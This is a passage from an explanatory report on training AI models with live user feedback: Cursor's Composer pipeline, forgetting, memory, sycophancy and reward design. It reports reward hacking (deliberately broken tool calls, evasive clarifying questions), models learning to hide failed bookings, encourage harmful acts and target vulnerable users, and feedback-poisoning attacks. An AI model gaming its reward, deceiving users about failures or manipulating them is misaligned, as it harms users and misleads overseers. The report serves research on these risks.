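3. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites, including CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, the new version goes live and the next cycle begins.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This speed keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Jackson and colleagues explain that the noisy reward requires large batches even with fresh data, and that old data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

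Short retraining cycles suit feedback that arrives quickly. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, but if a user reverts an edit the next morning, the version of the model that made it may be several releases old. Cursor would then have to ignore the revert or train on some off-policy data.

The tests before release, which are feedback from outside deployment, protect users from clearly bad updates but are less likely to catch small declines. At five hours per cycle, a provider could release about 34 versions in a week. If each version lost a tenth of a point on some skill, too little for any single test to detect, the week's loss would be 3.4 points. Comparing each version with a fixed older version, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the decline. Jackson and colleagues don't specify which comparison Cursor makes.

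Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions at the same time. It ran the test in Auto, a setting that leaves the choice of model to Cursor. The changes were:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

The company reported these figures itself, without error bars or sample sizes. Jackson and colleagues also don't state whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If 10% of users had sent a dissatisfied message before, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that to 9.7%, while a fall of 3.13 percentage points would bring it to 6.9%. Cursor has enough traffic that even small differences could be statistically reliable, but outsiders can't check whether they are.

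Unlike the before-and-after figures for Tencent's Echo, an A/B test rules out explanations such as a change in the mix of users, but it doesn't show why users were happier. Some may have complained less because the agent was faster. The share of edits that users keep would also rise if the agent avoided difficult edits, as Composer learned to do at one point.

### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer's first exploit used broken tool calls. Cursor originally discarded examples with incorrectly formatted tool calls. Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, so it never received a negative reward for the failure. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls in training as negative examples.

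Training can encourage behaviour that is absent from its data, probably because probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1, and the agent succeeds at a type of task 30% of the time. Honest attempts then earn −0.4 on average, so training makes them less likely, and some of their probability shifts to broken calls, which never receive a penalty. Once broken calls also earn −1, honest attempts are the better option again.

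In the other, more subtle exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

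Cursor hasn't published the new reward function, but an invented example shows what such a change could do. If a good edit earns +1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, the agent maximizes its expected reward by editing only when its chance of success is above 50%. If a question instead earns −0.2, the threshold falls to 40%. If the penalty for asking is too large, the agent will guess at ambiguous requests, so the designer must still decide how often it should ask.

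Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but harder to get away with, because users trying to get work done notice when the agent fails. Each exploit then serves as a bug report. This argument is plausible for broken tool calls, which leave the user with nothing. It is less convincing for clarifying questions, since many users would find a polite question reasonable, and Cursor found the problem through its own monitoring. Users are an even weaker safeguard when a model learns to manipulate them.

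### What repeated training preserves

Training on new feedback can also erase old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the divergence between the trained model and its starting point, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets. Models tend to forget less when trained by reinforcement learning than when trained to imitate given answers, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes this mainly to reinforcement learning's use of on-policy data. Roughly on-policy data, such as outputs sampled at the start of each pass through the dataset, also reduced forgetting.

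One way to reduce forgetting is on-policy replay, which mixes the model's own answers to earlier tasks into later training. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a sequence of tasks and measured backward transfer, the effect of later training on earlier tasks. Backward transfer was −13.93 without replay and −0.65 with a replay budget of 10%.

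But on-policy data doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its skills. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama online on WildChat requests alone, its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4 to 35.0. The reward came from a model that judged general answers, and this reward evidently did little to preserve Llama's mathematical skill.

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, designed a loop for repeated learning without numerical rewards. (Their method, OEL, is unrelated to Echo.) It addresses a practical difficulty: a provider can receive records of what an agent did on a user's computer, but it can't run new experiments there. Each round goes as follows:

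1. The agent works in the user's environment and records its actions and the responses to them.
2. On the provider's server, the same model reads these records one by one and adds general lessons to a growing list of notes.
3. The server gives the model situations from other records and has it write a new response to each without seeing the notes. A frozen copy of the model reads the notes and supplies target probabilities for every token of the response.
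4. Training moves the model towards those targets, and the updated model returns to the user.

Let $P_i$ be the model's distribution over the $i$-th token of its new response, without the notes, and let $Q_i$ be the frozen copy's distribution with them. For responses of $T$ tokens, the loss is the average divergence per token:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_1\,\|\,Q_1) + \dots + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_T\,\|\,Q_T)}{T}\right]$$

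SDPO's loss is very similar to OEL's, but SDPO uses one user's reply to judge one logged answer. OEL uses lessons from many attempts and has the model write fresh answers, so the data stay on-policy even though the situations come from a log.

Microsoft's researchers tested OEL on two small text games whose rules the model had to discover: Frozen Lake, where a player crosses a grid without falling into holes, and Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target. Success kept rising over repeated rounds. In the first round of Sokoban, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 7.5% of puzzles without help, 18.2% with the notes in its prompt, and 21.4% after training, without the notes. When trained on raw records instead of notes, it solved only 7.8%.

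Notes also worked better when they came from the model's own play. In Frozen Lake, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 31.1% with its own notes and 22.7% with a larger model's notes, perhaps because the larger model's strategies were too difficult for it. Training the model to imitate responses written with the notes in view made it worse at both the game and following unrelated instructions, whereas training it on its own responses preserved nearly all of its ability to follow those instructions.

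Learning is easier in the games than in deployment. When the player hits a wall or falls into a hole, the game's feedback is accurate, and the same rules apply in every round. Feedback in deployment can be unreliable, as when a developer thanks the agent for a patch that she hasn't tested.

### Polite users and false lessons

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied what happens when a model learns for weeks from feedback that can be wrong. A small model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, attempted 30 tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online store. Each night it trained, mostly by imitation, on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted and some from recent days. Kongsilp ran 127 such experiments, all with simulated users and some lasting a simulated year, and varied mainly the judge.

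In WebShop, the model started at about 13 points out of 100. Average scores were:

| Judge of the day's attempts | After 14 days | Later |
|---|---|---|
| None (no training) | 14.2 | |
| The true result | 63.2 | 61 after a year |
| The model itself | 27.0 | |
| The model itself, with the user's words | 23.1 | 5 after a year |
| A separate reader of users' reactions | 22.5 | |
| An improved separate reader | 45.1 | 14.7 after 60 days |

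The year-long runs were separate from the 14-day ones, and the runs with the two separate readers had more realistic users than those with the other judges in the table. In a single year-long run judged by the true result, the model stayed good, so nightly updates don't inevitably ruin a model. When the model judged its own work, it improved for about a week and then declined. None of four designs for storing the new weights, including some meant to protect earlier learning, prevented the decline.

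The first separate reader in the table often scored polite replies as approval. One simulated shopper asked for loafers, received nothing, and thanked the agent warmly for its effort before leaving. The reader gave this the highest score, so the model trained on a failure as if it were a success. Three of the five runs fell to between 0 and 3 points after learning from such cases on the first night. The improved reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It cut the share of polite complaints and give-ups counted as successes from 15.8% to 1.0%, and four of the five runs that used it stayed near the best possible level for two weeks.

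Those four then declined too, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. Clear verdicts were so rare that the model learned from only about two attempts a day. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this scarcity caused the decline. Other runs kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer lessons, which is evidence that scarcity alone didn't cause it.

Across 97 runs, those that drew a larger share of their lessons from failures tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, since a collapsed model produces only failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence because all runs began at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs with a separate reader learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 3 points or below.

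Users in WebShop knew whether the agent had bought the right thing. Kongsilp also used τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which customers can't see the database that determines success. On τ²-bench, 80% of the attempts the improved reader accepted were failures for which the customer had sincerely thanked the agent. A model with 1.7 billion parameters went from completing 23% of test tasks to 4% in 30 days. No reader of reactions could have prevented this, because the customers didn't know what had gone wrong.

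Training the same model only on true successes also caused problems. About three quarters of those successes were airline tasks, which the model found easier. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but its score on telecom tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. The tests were small, with three runs per condition, and there was no run without training for comparison.

These collapses may be less severe in larger models and harder tasks. The WebShop model learned and lost little besides the habit of completing a purchase. It bought something in 19% of test tasks at first and in 99% after two weeks of correct lessons, but it did not choose better products. One wrong example can undo a simple habit like this more easily than a broad skill. Still, the model had produced all of these failures itself, so the results show that on-policy data does not protect against false lessons.

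### Keeping lessons outside the weights

A provider can store lessons as text for the agent to look up, instead of changing the model's weights. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem tested this on the banking tasks in τ-bench in *Learning on the Job* (July 2026; not Feng's talk of the same name). After each attempt, the agent wrote one rule of the form "when this happens, do that". In one condition, it knew only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Each agent attempted 97 tasks four times. Even the baseline agent, which had no memory, could search about 700 policy documents.

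| Agent | Without memory | Success or failure only | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |

Another model can also use stored lessons, whereas weight updates are hard to transfer. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when it read the rules Claude had collected, and Claude succeeded in 31.4% with Mistral's rules. An agent that stores lessons can still fail at tasks it has already solved. With corrections, Mistral solved a task again only 65% of the time after solving it once, because it had to find the right rule and apply it correctly.

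The experiment favours memory because the agents met the same tasks repeatedly, though with varied conversations, and the feedback contained no errors. Each condition ran only once, and all three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. They didn't train any weights for comparison. In OEL's limited comparison of that kind, training beat keeping the same notes in the prompt, by 31.1% to 23.8% in Frozen Lake. Notes also stopped helping as they filled the prompt. In the OpenClaw-RL experiment with a separate model for each simulated user, notes and weight updates worked about equally fast.

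Memory therefore seems best suited to particular facts, such as a company's refund rules or a developer's wish to leave shared functions alone, while training can build habits that apply to every task. Old feedback still becomes less relevant when the weights are frozen, because each new rule in memory changes the agent's behaviour. But an engineer can read a false rule in memory and delete it, whereas to remove a false lesson from the weights, she would have to retrain the model or return to an earlier version and lose everything it had learned since.

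## What goes wrong when a model is trained to please its users

Kongsilp's simulated customers thanked an agent for failures because they were polite or couldn't see what had gone wrong. The agent hadn't caused this, but training on their thanks still made the agent worse. A model can also learn to produce such thanks by misleading users, for example by telling a developer that a failed deployment succeeded.

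### From approval to influence

The argument that training will encourage this has three steps:

1. Users' approval is an imperfect sign of whether an answer benefited them.
2. A model can raise approval in ways that don't benefit users, such as flattering them, hiding a failure or encouraging what they already want to do.
3. Training makes whatever raises approval more likely, so it rewards influence over users as well as help.

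Like an AI judge's score, approval can be split into a sum:

$$r(x,y) = b(x,y) + m(x,y)$$

Here $b$ is the part of the reward that comes from real benefit, and $m$ is the part that comes from everything else about answer $y$ in situation $x$ that affects the user's reaction. The policy gradient uses only their sum. Suppose an honest report of a failed deployment has $b = 3$ and $m = -2$, because people dislike bad news, while a false report of success has $b = 0$ and $m = 4$. The honest report gets a reward of 1 and the false one gets 4. If the model occasionally writes the false report, training can reinforce it, even if the model never planned to deceive anyone.

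Recent experiments support the first step. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and gave the baseline no such instructions. On a test in which a user repeatedly argues for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 with the accuracy-first version and 4.41 with the baseline.

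The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so people may have disliked the way it disagreed. The study measured accuracy in a separate test, so it doesn't show that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer. Neither sycophantic version earned significantly better ratings than the baseline, which suggests extra flattery may stop raising ratings once a model is already agreeable.

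People also seem to choose sycophantic models for reasons other than the quality of their advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Compared with people who chose another AI, they were more likely to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

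The second step is easier in deployment than in a laboratory. A user's messages, and sometimes stored notes about her, give the model evidence of what kind of person will judge the answer. The model usually has no such evidence about paid annotators, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many of them share.

The third step depends on the reward. Anthropic's researchers tested a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement. *Who's in Charge?* reports that selecting the answers this model scored highest did little to increase or reduce this behaviour. A reward straight from users may have a stronger effect.

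### Four settings with simulated users

An experiment from November 2024 tested the whole argument on a small model of the time. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. They repeated the following cycle until users' ratings stopped rising:

1. The current model answers simulated users, whose situations Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written in advance.
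2. A language model plays the user and rates the answers from 1 to 10. This was Llama-3-8B-Instruct in three settings and GPT-4o-mini in the fourth, where Llama wasn't realistic enough.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. KTO, which can learn from such single labels, updates the model.

The settings covered about 128,000 starting situations:

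| Setting | Situation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user feels tempted by drugs, theft, gambling or violence | Support for the temptation | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | A booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, discourage the booking or ignore the error |
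| Advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | A user's question reveals a political opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few training cycles and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from work. The trained model praised the plan and suggested how to hide it.

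Similar behaviour emerged in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It also carried over to situations outside the training data. For instance, the model trained in the advice setting consistently lied about bookings. Training on longer conversations of up to 10 steps was unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm. The researchers attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

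Williams and colleagues call this behaviour feedback gaming. They distinguish it from tampering, which would change the user in deeper and more lasting ways, for example by altering her values.

### Harm aimed at 2% of users

Most people who ask a chatbot about an addiction probably don't reward it for encouraging the addiction. The researchers therefore mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. "Gameable" users rated encouragement highly, and the model saw notes describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users preferred sound advice, and their notes described them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the rest appropriately.

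Some invented ratings show why a large majority of sensible users doesn't prevent this:

| | Encouragement | Sound advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gameable user | 9 | 5 |
| Other user | 2 | 7 |

If the model can't distinguish gameable users from the rest, encouraging everyone gets a higher average rating than giving everyone sound advice only when more than 56% of users are gameable. When 2% are gameable, encouragement would average 2.14 and sound advice 6.96. If the model can distinguish them, its best policy is to encourage the gameable users and give the others sound advice, whatever the size of each group. In the 2% case, this raises the average rating to 7.04. The gain of 0.08 is enough to make the targeted policy optimal, but it would be hard to spot in a provider's overall figures.

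Selecting conversations with extreme ratings can also give a minority of users more weight. The paper's pseudocode takes the top-rated 6.25% of all conversations as positive examples. If gameable users gave the highest ratings, 2% of users could supply up to 32% of these examples. A live product could have the same problem if the users who are easiest to please are also the most eager to rate conversations.

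The model could identify gameable users without reading that they were gullible. In further tests, with equal numbers of both kinds of user, it learned the harmful behaviour faster when the only clue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. When the opening situations were identical, the model had to work out a user's type during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% with the others, so people who would never reward harmful advice can still receive it by mistake.

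### Safeguards and what they missed

Continuing safety training alongside training on users' ratings reduced harmful behaviour only a little, even when the researchers drew as much as 75% of the training data from two public safety datasets. This may be because the safety examples don't contain the situations in which harmful answers earn high ratings. A model could then behave well in conversations like the safety examples and still give harmful answers where they earn high ratings.

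They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each update. They tried a general instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point scale of harm, and using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting, and it failed in two ways.

In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that the judge had accepted. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed many subtler cases, even though it could see the failed tool calls and its instructions explained that users couldn't see them and that hiding an error was deception. Filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts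 about the weather at their destination.

Standard evaluations also mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues tested their models on two sycophancy benchmarks and one for toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even when every user in training had been gameable. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. These benchmarks contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. With added safety data, a model could even score better than before and still give harmful advice.

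When the researchers asked a trained model to reason before it answered, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This suggests that searching the reasoning only for openly bad intentions would miss many harmful answers. It is weak evidence about the model's motives, though, because the researchers had to use a very insistent prompt to get detailed explanations, and written reasoning may not reflect what produced an answer.

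### How realistic are these users?

The simulated users may have rewarded things that real people wouldn't. Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that made some users gameable, the booking tool always failed, and harmful choices in the advice setting led to good experiences. The researchers concede that parts of the setup are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it does. The 2% result suggests that a model could learn to target real users who reward harmful answers, even if there are only a few of them. Feedback from other users is limited too, since no user can object to a hidden error.

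They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead paid evaluators about whether answers were correct. They expect users to be easier to exploit than the evaluators, because the model knows more about users. Repeating their own experiment with real people would be expensive and could harm the participants.

This reply is convincing about what can happen, but it doesn't show that a 2% minority would be enough in a real product. The simulated users reacted consistently, and in the 2% experiment the notes described their character. Real users rarely rate answers, and their vulnerability may be much harder to recognise, so the signals could be too weak or inconsistent for a model to learn from. But a large provider has far more conversations in which to find a pattern than these researchers did.

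### The GPT-4o update

A few months later, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update for being too sycophantic. It had released the update, a new version of GPT-4o, on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

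The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither statement reports an experiment that removed only the ratings, so their contribution remains uncertain.

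Before release, the update had generally done well in offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions without live users. The small group of users who tried it in A/B tests also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

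The A/B tests were a poor check on this kind of error. OpenAI used them to measure thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. If training on ratings makes a model more flattering, a test that counts ratings may record the flattery as an improvement. The expert testers' doubts were more informative because the testers were judging the model by a different standard.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, the company had said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose between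 several default personalities.

### What researchers have measured since

Sycophancy is still common in at least one newer OpenAI model. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions agreed with users' stated views 71.7% to 79.9% of the time on three sets of questions, where 50% would be neutral. When users said they liked a piece of work, the model's feedback was more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that had a clear result. Naveed and Fain tested a small model outside ChatGPT and didn't run GPT-4o for comparison, so the figures don't show whether OpenAI's changes worked. They also don't show how much of the sycophancy came from training on users' ratings.

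Instructions to put accuracy first reduced that last figure to 65.2% and greatly improved accuracy under pressure, while scores on ordinary knowledge questions hardly changed. The model could therefore often produce the right answer but abandoned it when a user objected. A provider can apparently reduce sycophancy a good deal without retraining, but if it chose between the two versions by user satisfaction, it would probably keep the more sycophantic one.

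Meta has tested training on approval with real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether someone will respond to an answer with a "Love" reaction. Meta's researchers combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and the trained model received 28% more Love reactions in live A/B tests. They also report reward hacking, which they had to limit by balancing the rewards. The increase confirms that training can raise approval in a real product, but it doesn't show that people got better help, because Love reactions were what the training aimed to increase.

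In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers looked for possible harm to users, namely conversations that could leave them with false beliefs or in which they handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The paper notes that the sharp increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models but doesn't attribute it to them. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started to leave ratings.

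### Feedback in bad faith

The users discussed so far gave sincere ratings, but some people may use ratings to change a model deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone with no special access could do this using only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers used two open models of about 7 billion parameters and simulated the feedback logs rather than using a live product. Most of their tests used 2,000 training examples, 10% of them corrupt.

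After training with KTO, the main model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so a provider that checked only those scores would have missed the change.

The false facts appeared much less often when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, it usually gave its original answers. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them corrupt, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure programming habits were easier to teach. With the standard 2,000 examples, 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended programming tasks contained a security flaw that the corrupt feedback had favoured. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already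 knows how to do than to replace its knowledge.

They also trained a model with DPO and describe the effects as comparable, but report much lower figures, 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open answers. The vulnerability therefore isn't unique to KTO, but its size may depend heavily on the training method.

A large amount of honest feedback did not reliably prevent the attack. When the researchers mixed 100 corrupt examples of false news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the attack still succeeded 73% of the time. They attribute this to the corrupt examples all pushing the model in one direction on one topic, while ordinary feedback mostly concerns other topics and doesn't counteract them. A small group of sincere users who all reward the same harmful behaviour could have the same effect.

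The main experiments tested no defences. Hillel and colleagues recommend auditing user feedback before training on it, and they contacted major providers about the problem. They couldn't assess any private safeguards that commercial systems already have. The effect depended mainly on the number of corrupt examples, so a provider could limit how many ratings it accepts from each account. An attacker with many accounts might get around that limit.

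### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users catch a cheating model more reliably than simulations do, because they need the work to succeed. Whether this is true depends on what users can see before they react. Suppose a coding agent fails to deploy a fix. An honest report earns approval with probability $h$. A false report of success earns approval with probability $g$ if the developer hasn't discovered the failure, and never if she has. If she discovers it in time with probability $d$, the false report earns more approval whenever

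$$(1-d)\,g > h, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d < 1 - \frac{h}{g}$$

With $h = 0.2$ and $g = 0.8$, lying earns a higher average rating than honesty unless developers discover at least 75% of the failures before they give their ratings. A failure that a developer discovers the next day doesn't affect the rating she has already given.

Users could notice Composer's broken tool calls immediately, but Williams and colleagues' booking model exploited an error that its users couldn't see, and real customers couldn't have seen it either.

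When real users rated their conversations with Claude, those that could distort someone's beliefs, judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Where the harm seemed to have happened, ratings were still above average if users had adopted false beliefs. They were well below average if users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. This fits the idea that users penalise the harm they recognise. But the researchers often identified cases of users acting against their values by their expressions of regret, which makes the low ratings less surprising. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

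Some users recognise sycophancy and object to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines what ChatGPT users wrote about it. Some complained that constant validation made the model's feedback meaningless, and some lost confidence in their own work when they realised the praise had been flattery. By then, they might already have given the flattery a thumbs-up. Others valued the validation and said it had helped them emotionally, so users who notice the same behaviour may give the model opposite feedback.

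The GPT-4o update supports part of the claim. Within days of releasing the model to everyone, OpenAI learned, partly from user feedback, of a problem that its offline evaluations had missed. But the A/B tests before the release had also used real people, who didn't expose the problem and whose approval helped persuade OpenAI to release the model.

Developers can judge an agent's work better than people who want emotional support can, because they can run its code. But code with a security flaw can work well in ordinary use, so a developer may approve it as readily as a safe version. A simulation or an automatic check can inspect things the developer never looks at, such as a failed tool call in a log. That would be enough to catch a false claim of success, but in the booking experiment a judge with access to the failed calls still missed much of the subtler steering.

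## Combining users' feedback with outside feedback

Users and outside checks miss different faults, so a provider has good reason to use both kinds of feedback, but it then needs a rule for when they conflict. It can add the two rewards together, train for users' approval while requiring a minimum outside reward, or train on users' feedback alone and use an outside evaluation to choose which versions to release.

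### A weighted sum

Let $u(x,y)$ be the users' score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $e(x,y)$ the score from outside judges, both between 0 and 1. With a weight $w$ on users, the combined reward is

$$r(x,y) = w\,u(x,y) + (1-w)\,e(x,y)$$

Suppose a developer asks for a review of code she is proud of. A candid review scores 0.5 with users and 0.9 with outside judges, while a flattering one scores 0.9 with users and 0.4 with outside judges. If users' scores have weight $w$ and outside judges' scores have weight $1 - w$, the candid review's reward is $0.9 - 0.4w$ and the flattering one's is $0.4 + 0.5w$. The candid review therefore earns the higher reward only when $w$ is below 5/9 (about 0.56).

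At $w = 0.5$ the candid review scores 0.70 and the other scores 0.65, but at $w = 0.6$ the candid review scores 0.66 and the other 0.70. Training can turn these small differences into opposite behaviour. If the reference model writes the two reviews equally often and the divergence penalty has $\beta = 0.01$, the best policy writes the candid one 99% of the time at $w = 0.5$ and 2% of the time at $w = 0.6$. With $\beta = 0.5$ that share only falls from 52% to 48%, but then the model learns little from either kind of feedback.

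The threshold also differs between prompts. If flattery gains $\Delta u$ with users and costs $\Delta e$ with outside judges, candour wins while

$$w < \frac{\Delta e}{\Delta u + \Delta e}$$

If flattery raises the user's score by 0.8 and lowers the judge's by only 0.2, the limit on the weight given to users' feedback is 0.2. A weight between 0.2 and 5/9 would therefore keep the code review honest but still produce flattery on this request. The limit also depends on the scale of the scores. If the provider recorded users' scores out of 10 and left the judges' scores as they were, the limit in the code review would fall from 5/9 to 1/9.

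*A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) describes an industrial system that picks out and explains key phrases from product descriptions. The system's policy is trained on rewards that combine offline measures of quality, such as precision and coverage, with users' clicks and likes. As training converged, the policy tended to drift towards the rewards with the highest weights, and other measures got worse.

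### A constraint

The second method maximises users' approval among the policies that outside judges find acceptable:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[u(x,y)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[e(x,y)] \ge c$$

A well-known version is Safe RLHF, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) summarises. It maximises a reward for helpfulness while keeping the average of a separate harm score below a limit. Annotators supply both signals there, but the mathematics is the same if users supply the reward. Leaving out the divergence penalty, training works on

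$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[u(x,y)] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[e(x,y)] - c\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average outside score is below $c$ and falls while the average is above $c$. A higher $\lambda$ gives outside feedback more influence over the next update.

Suppose $c = 0.7$ and the model flatters everyone. Its average outside score is 0.4, which is below $c$, so $\lambda$ rises. Flattery gains 0.4 from users and loses $0.5\lambda$ from the outside score, so the two reviews earn the same total reward at $\lambda = 0.8$. This is the same trade-off as a weight of 5/9. With the constraint, the weight is found during training and the designer chooses a minimum standard, which is easier to explain and defend than a weight.

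A limit on the average outside score still permits some flattery. A model that writes candid reviews 60% of the time and flattering ones 40% of the time averages exactly 0.7. It could reserve the flattery for the people who reward it most, as Williams and colleagues' model did with its gameable users. Requiring every answer to score at least 0.7 would rule out the flattering review, but it would also rule out good answers that the judges wrongly score below 0.7. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the finished model will meet its limit, and proposes a version that meets it with high confidence.

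*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) uses a softer rule. A reward model scores each answer's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 1, and an answer with zero safety gets zero reward, however helpful it is. Multiplying two scores has this effect. In the code review example, multiplying the users' score by the outside judges' score would give the candid review 0.45 and the flattering one 0.36. But if the outside judges gave the flattering review 0.55, its product would be 0.495 and it would beat the candid one.

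A provider can also cap how far the model is trained to raise users' approval. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method by Moskovitz and colleagues that finds the value at which a reward stops tracking quality, then trains the model to reach that value but not exceed it. Finding that value for users' approval would require a better measure of quality to compare approval with.

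### A gate before release

If users' feedback has taught a model to flatter, an outside evaluation before release can lead the provider to reject the new version and keep the old one. The evaluation doesn't change the gradient, so it doesn't correct the training. Cursor runs such an evaluation on each new version of Composer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends following a high reward-model score with fresh human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

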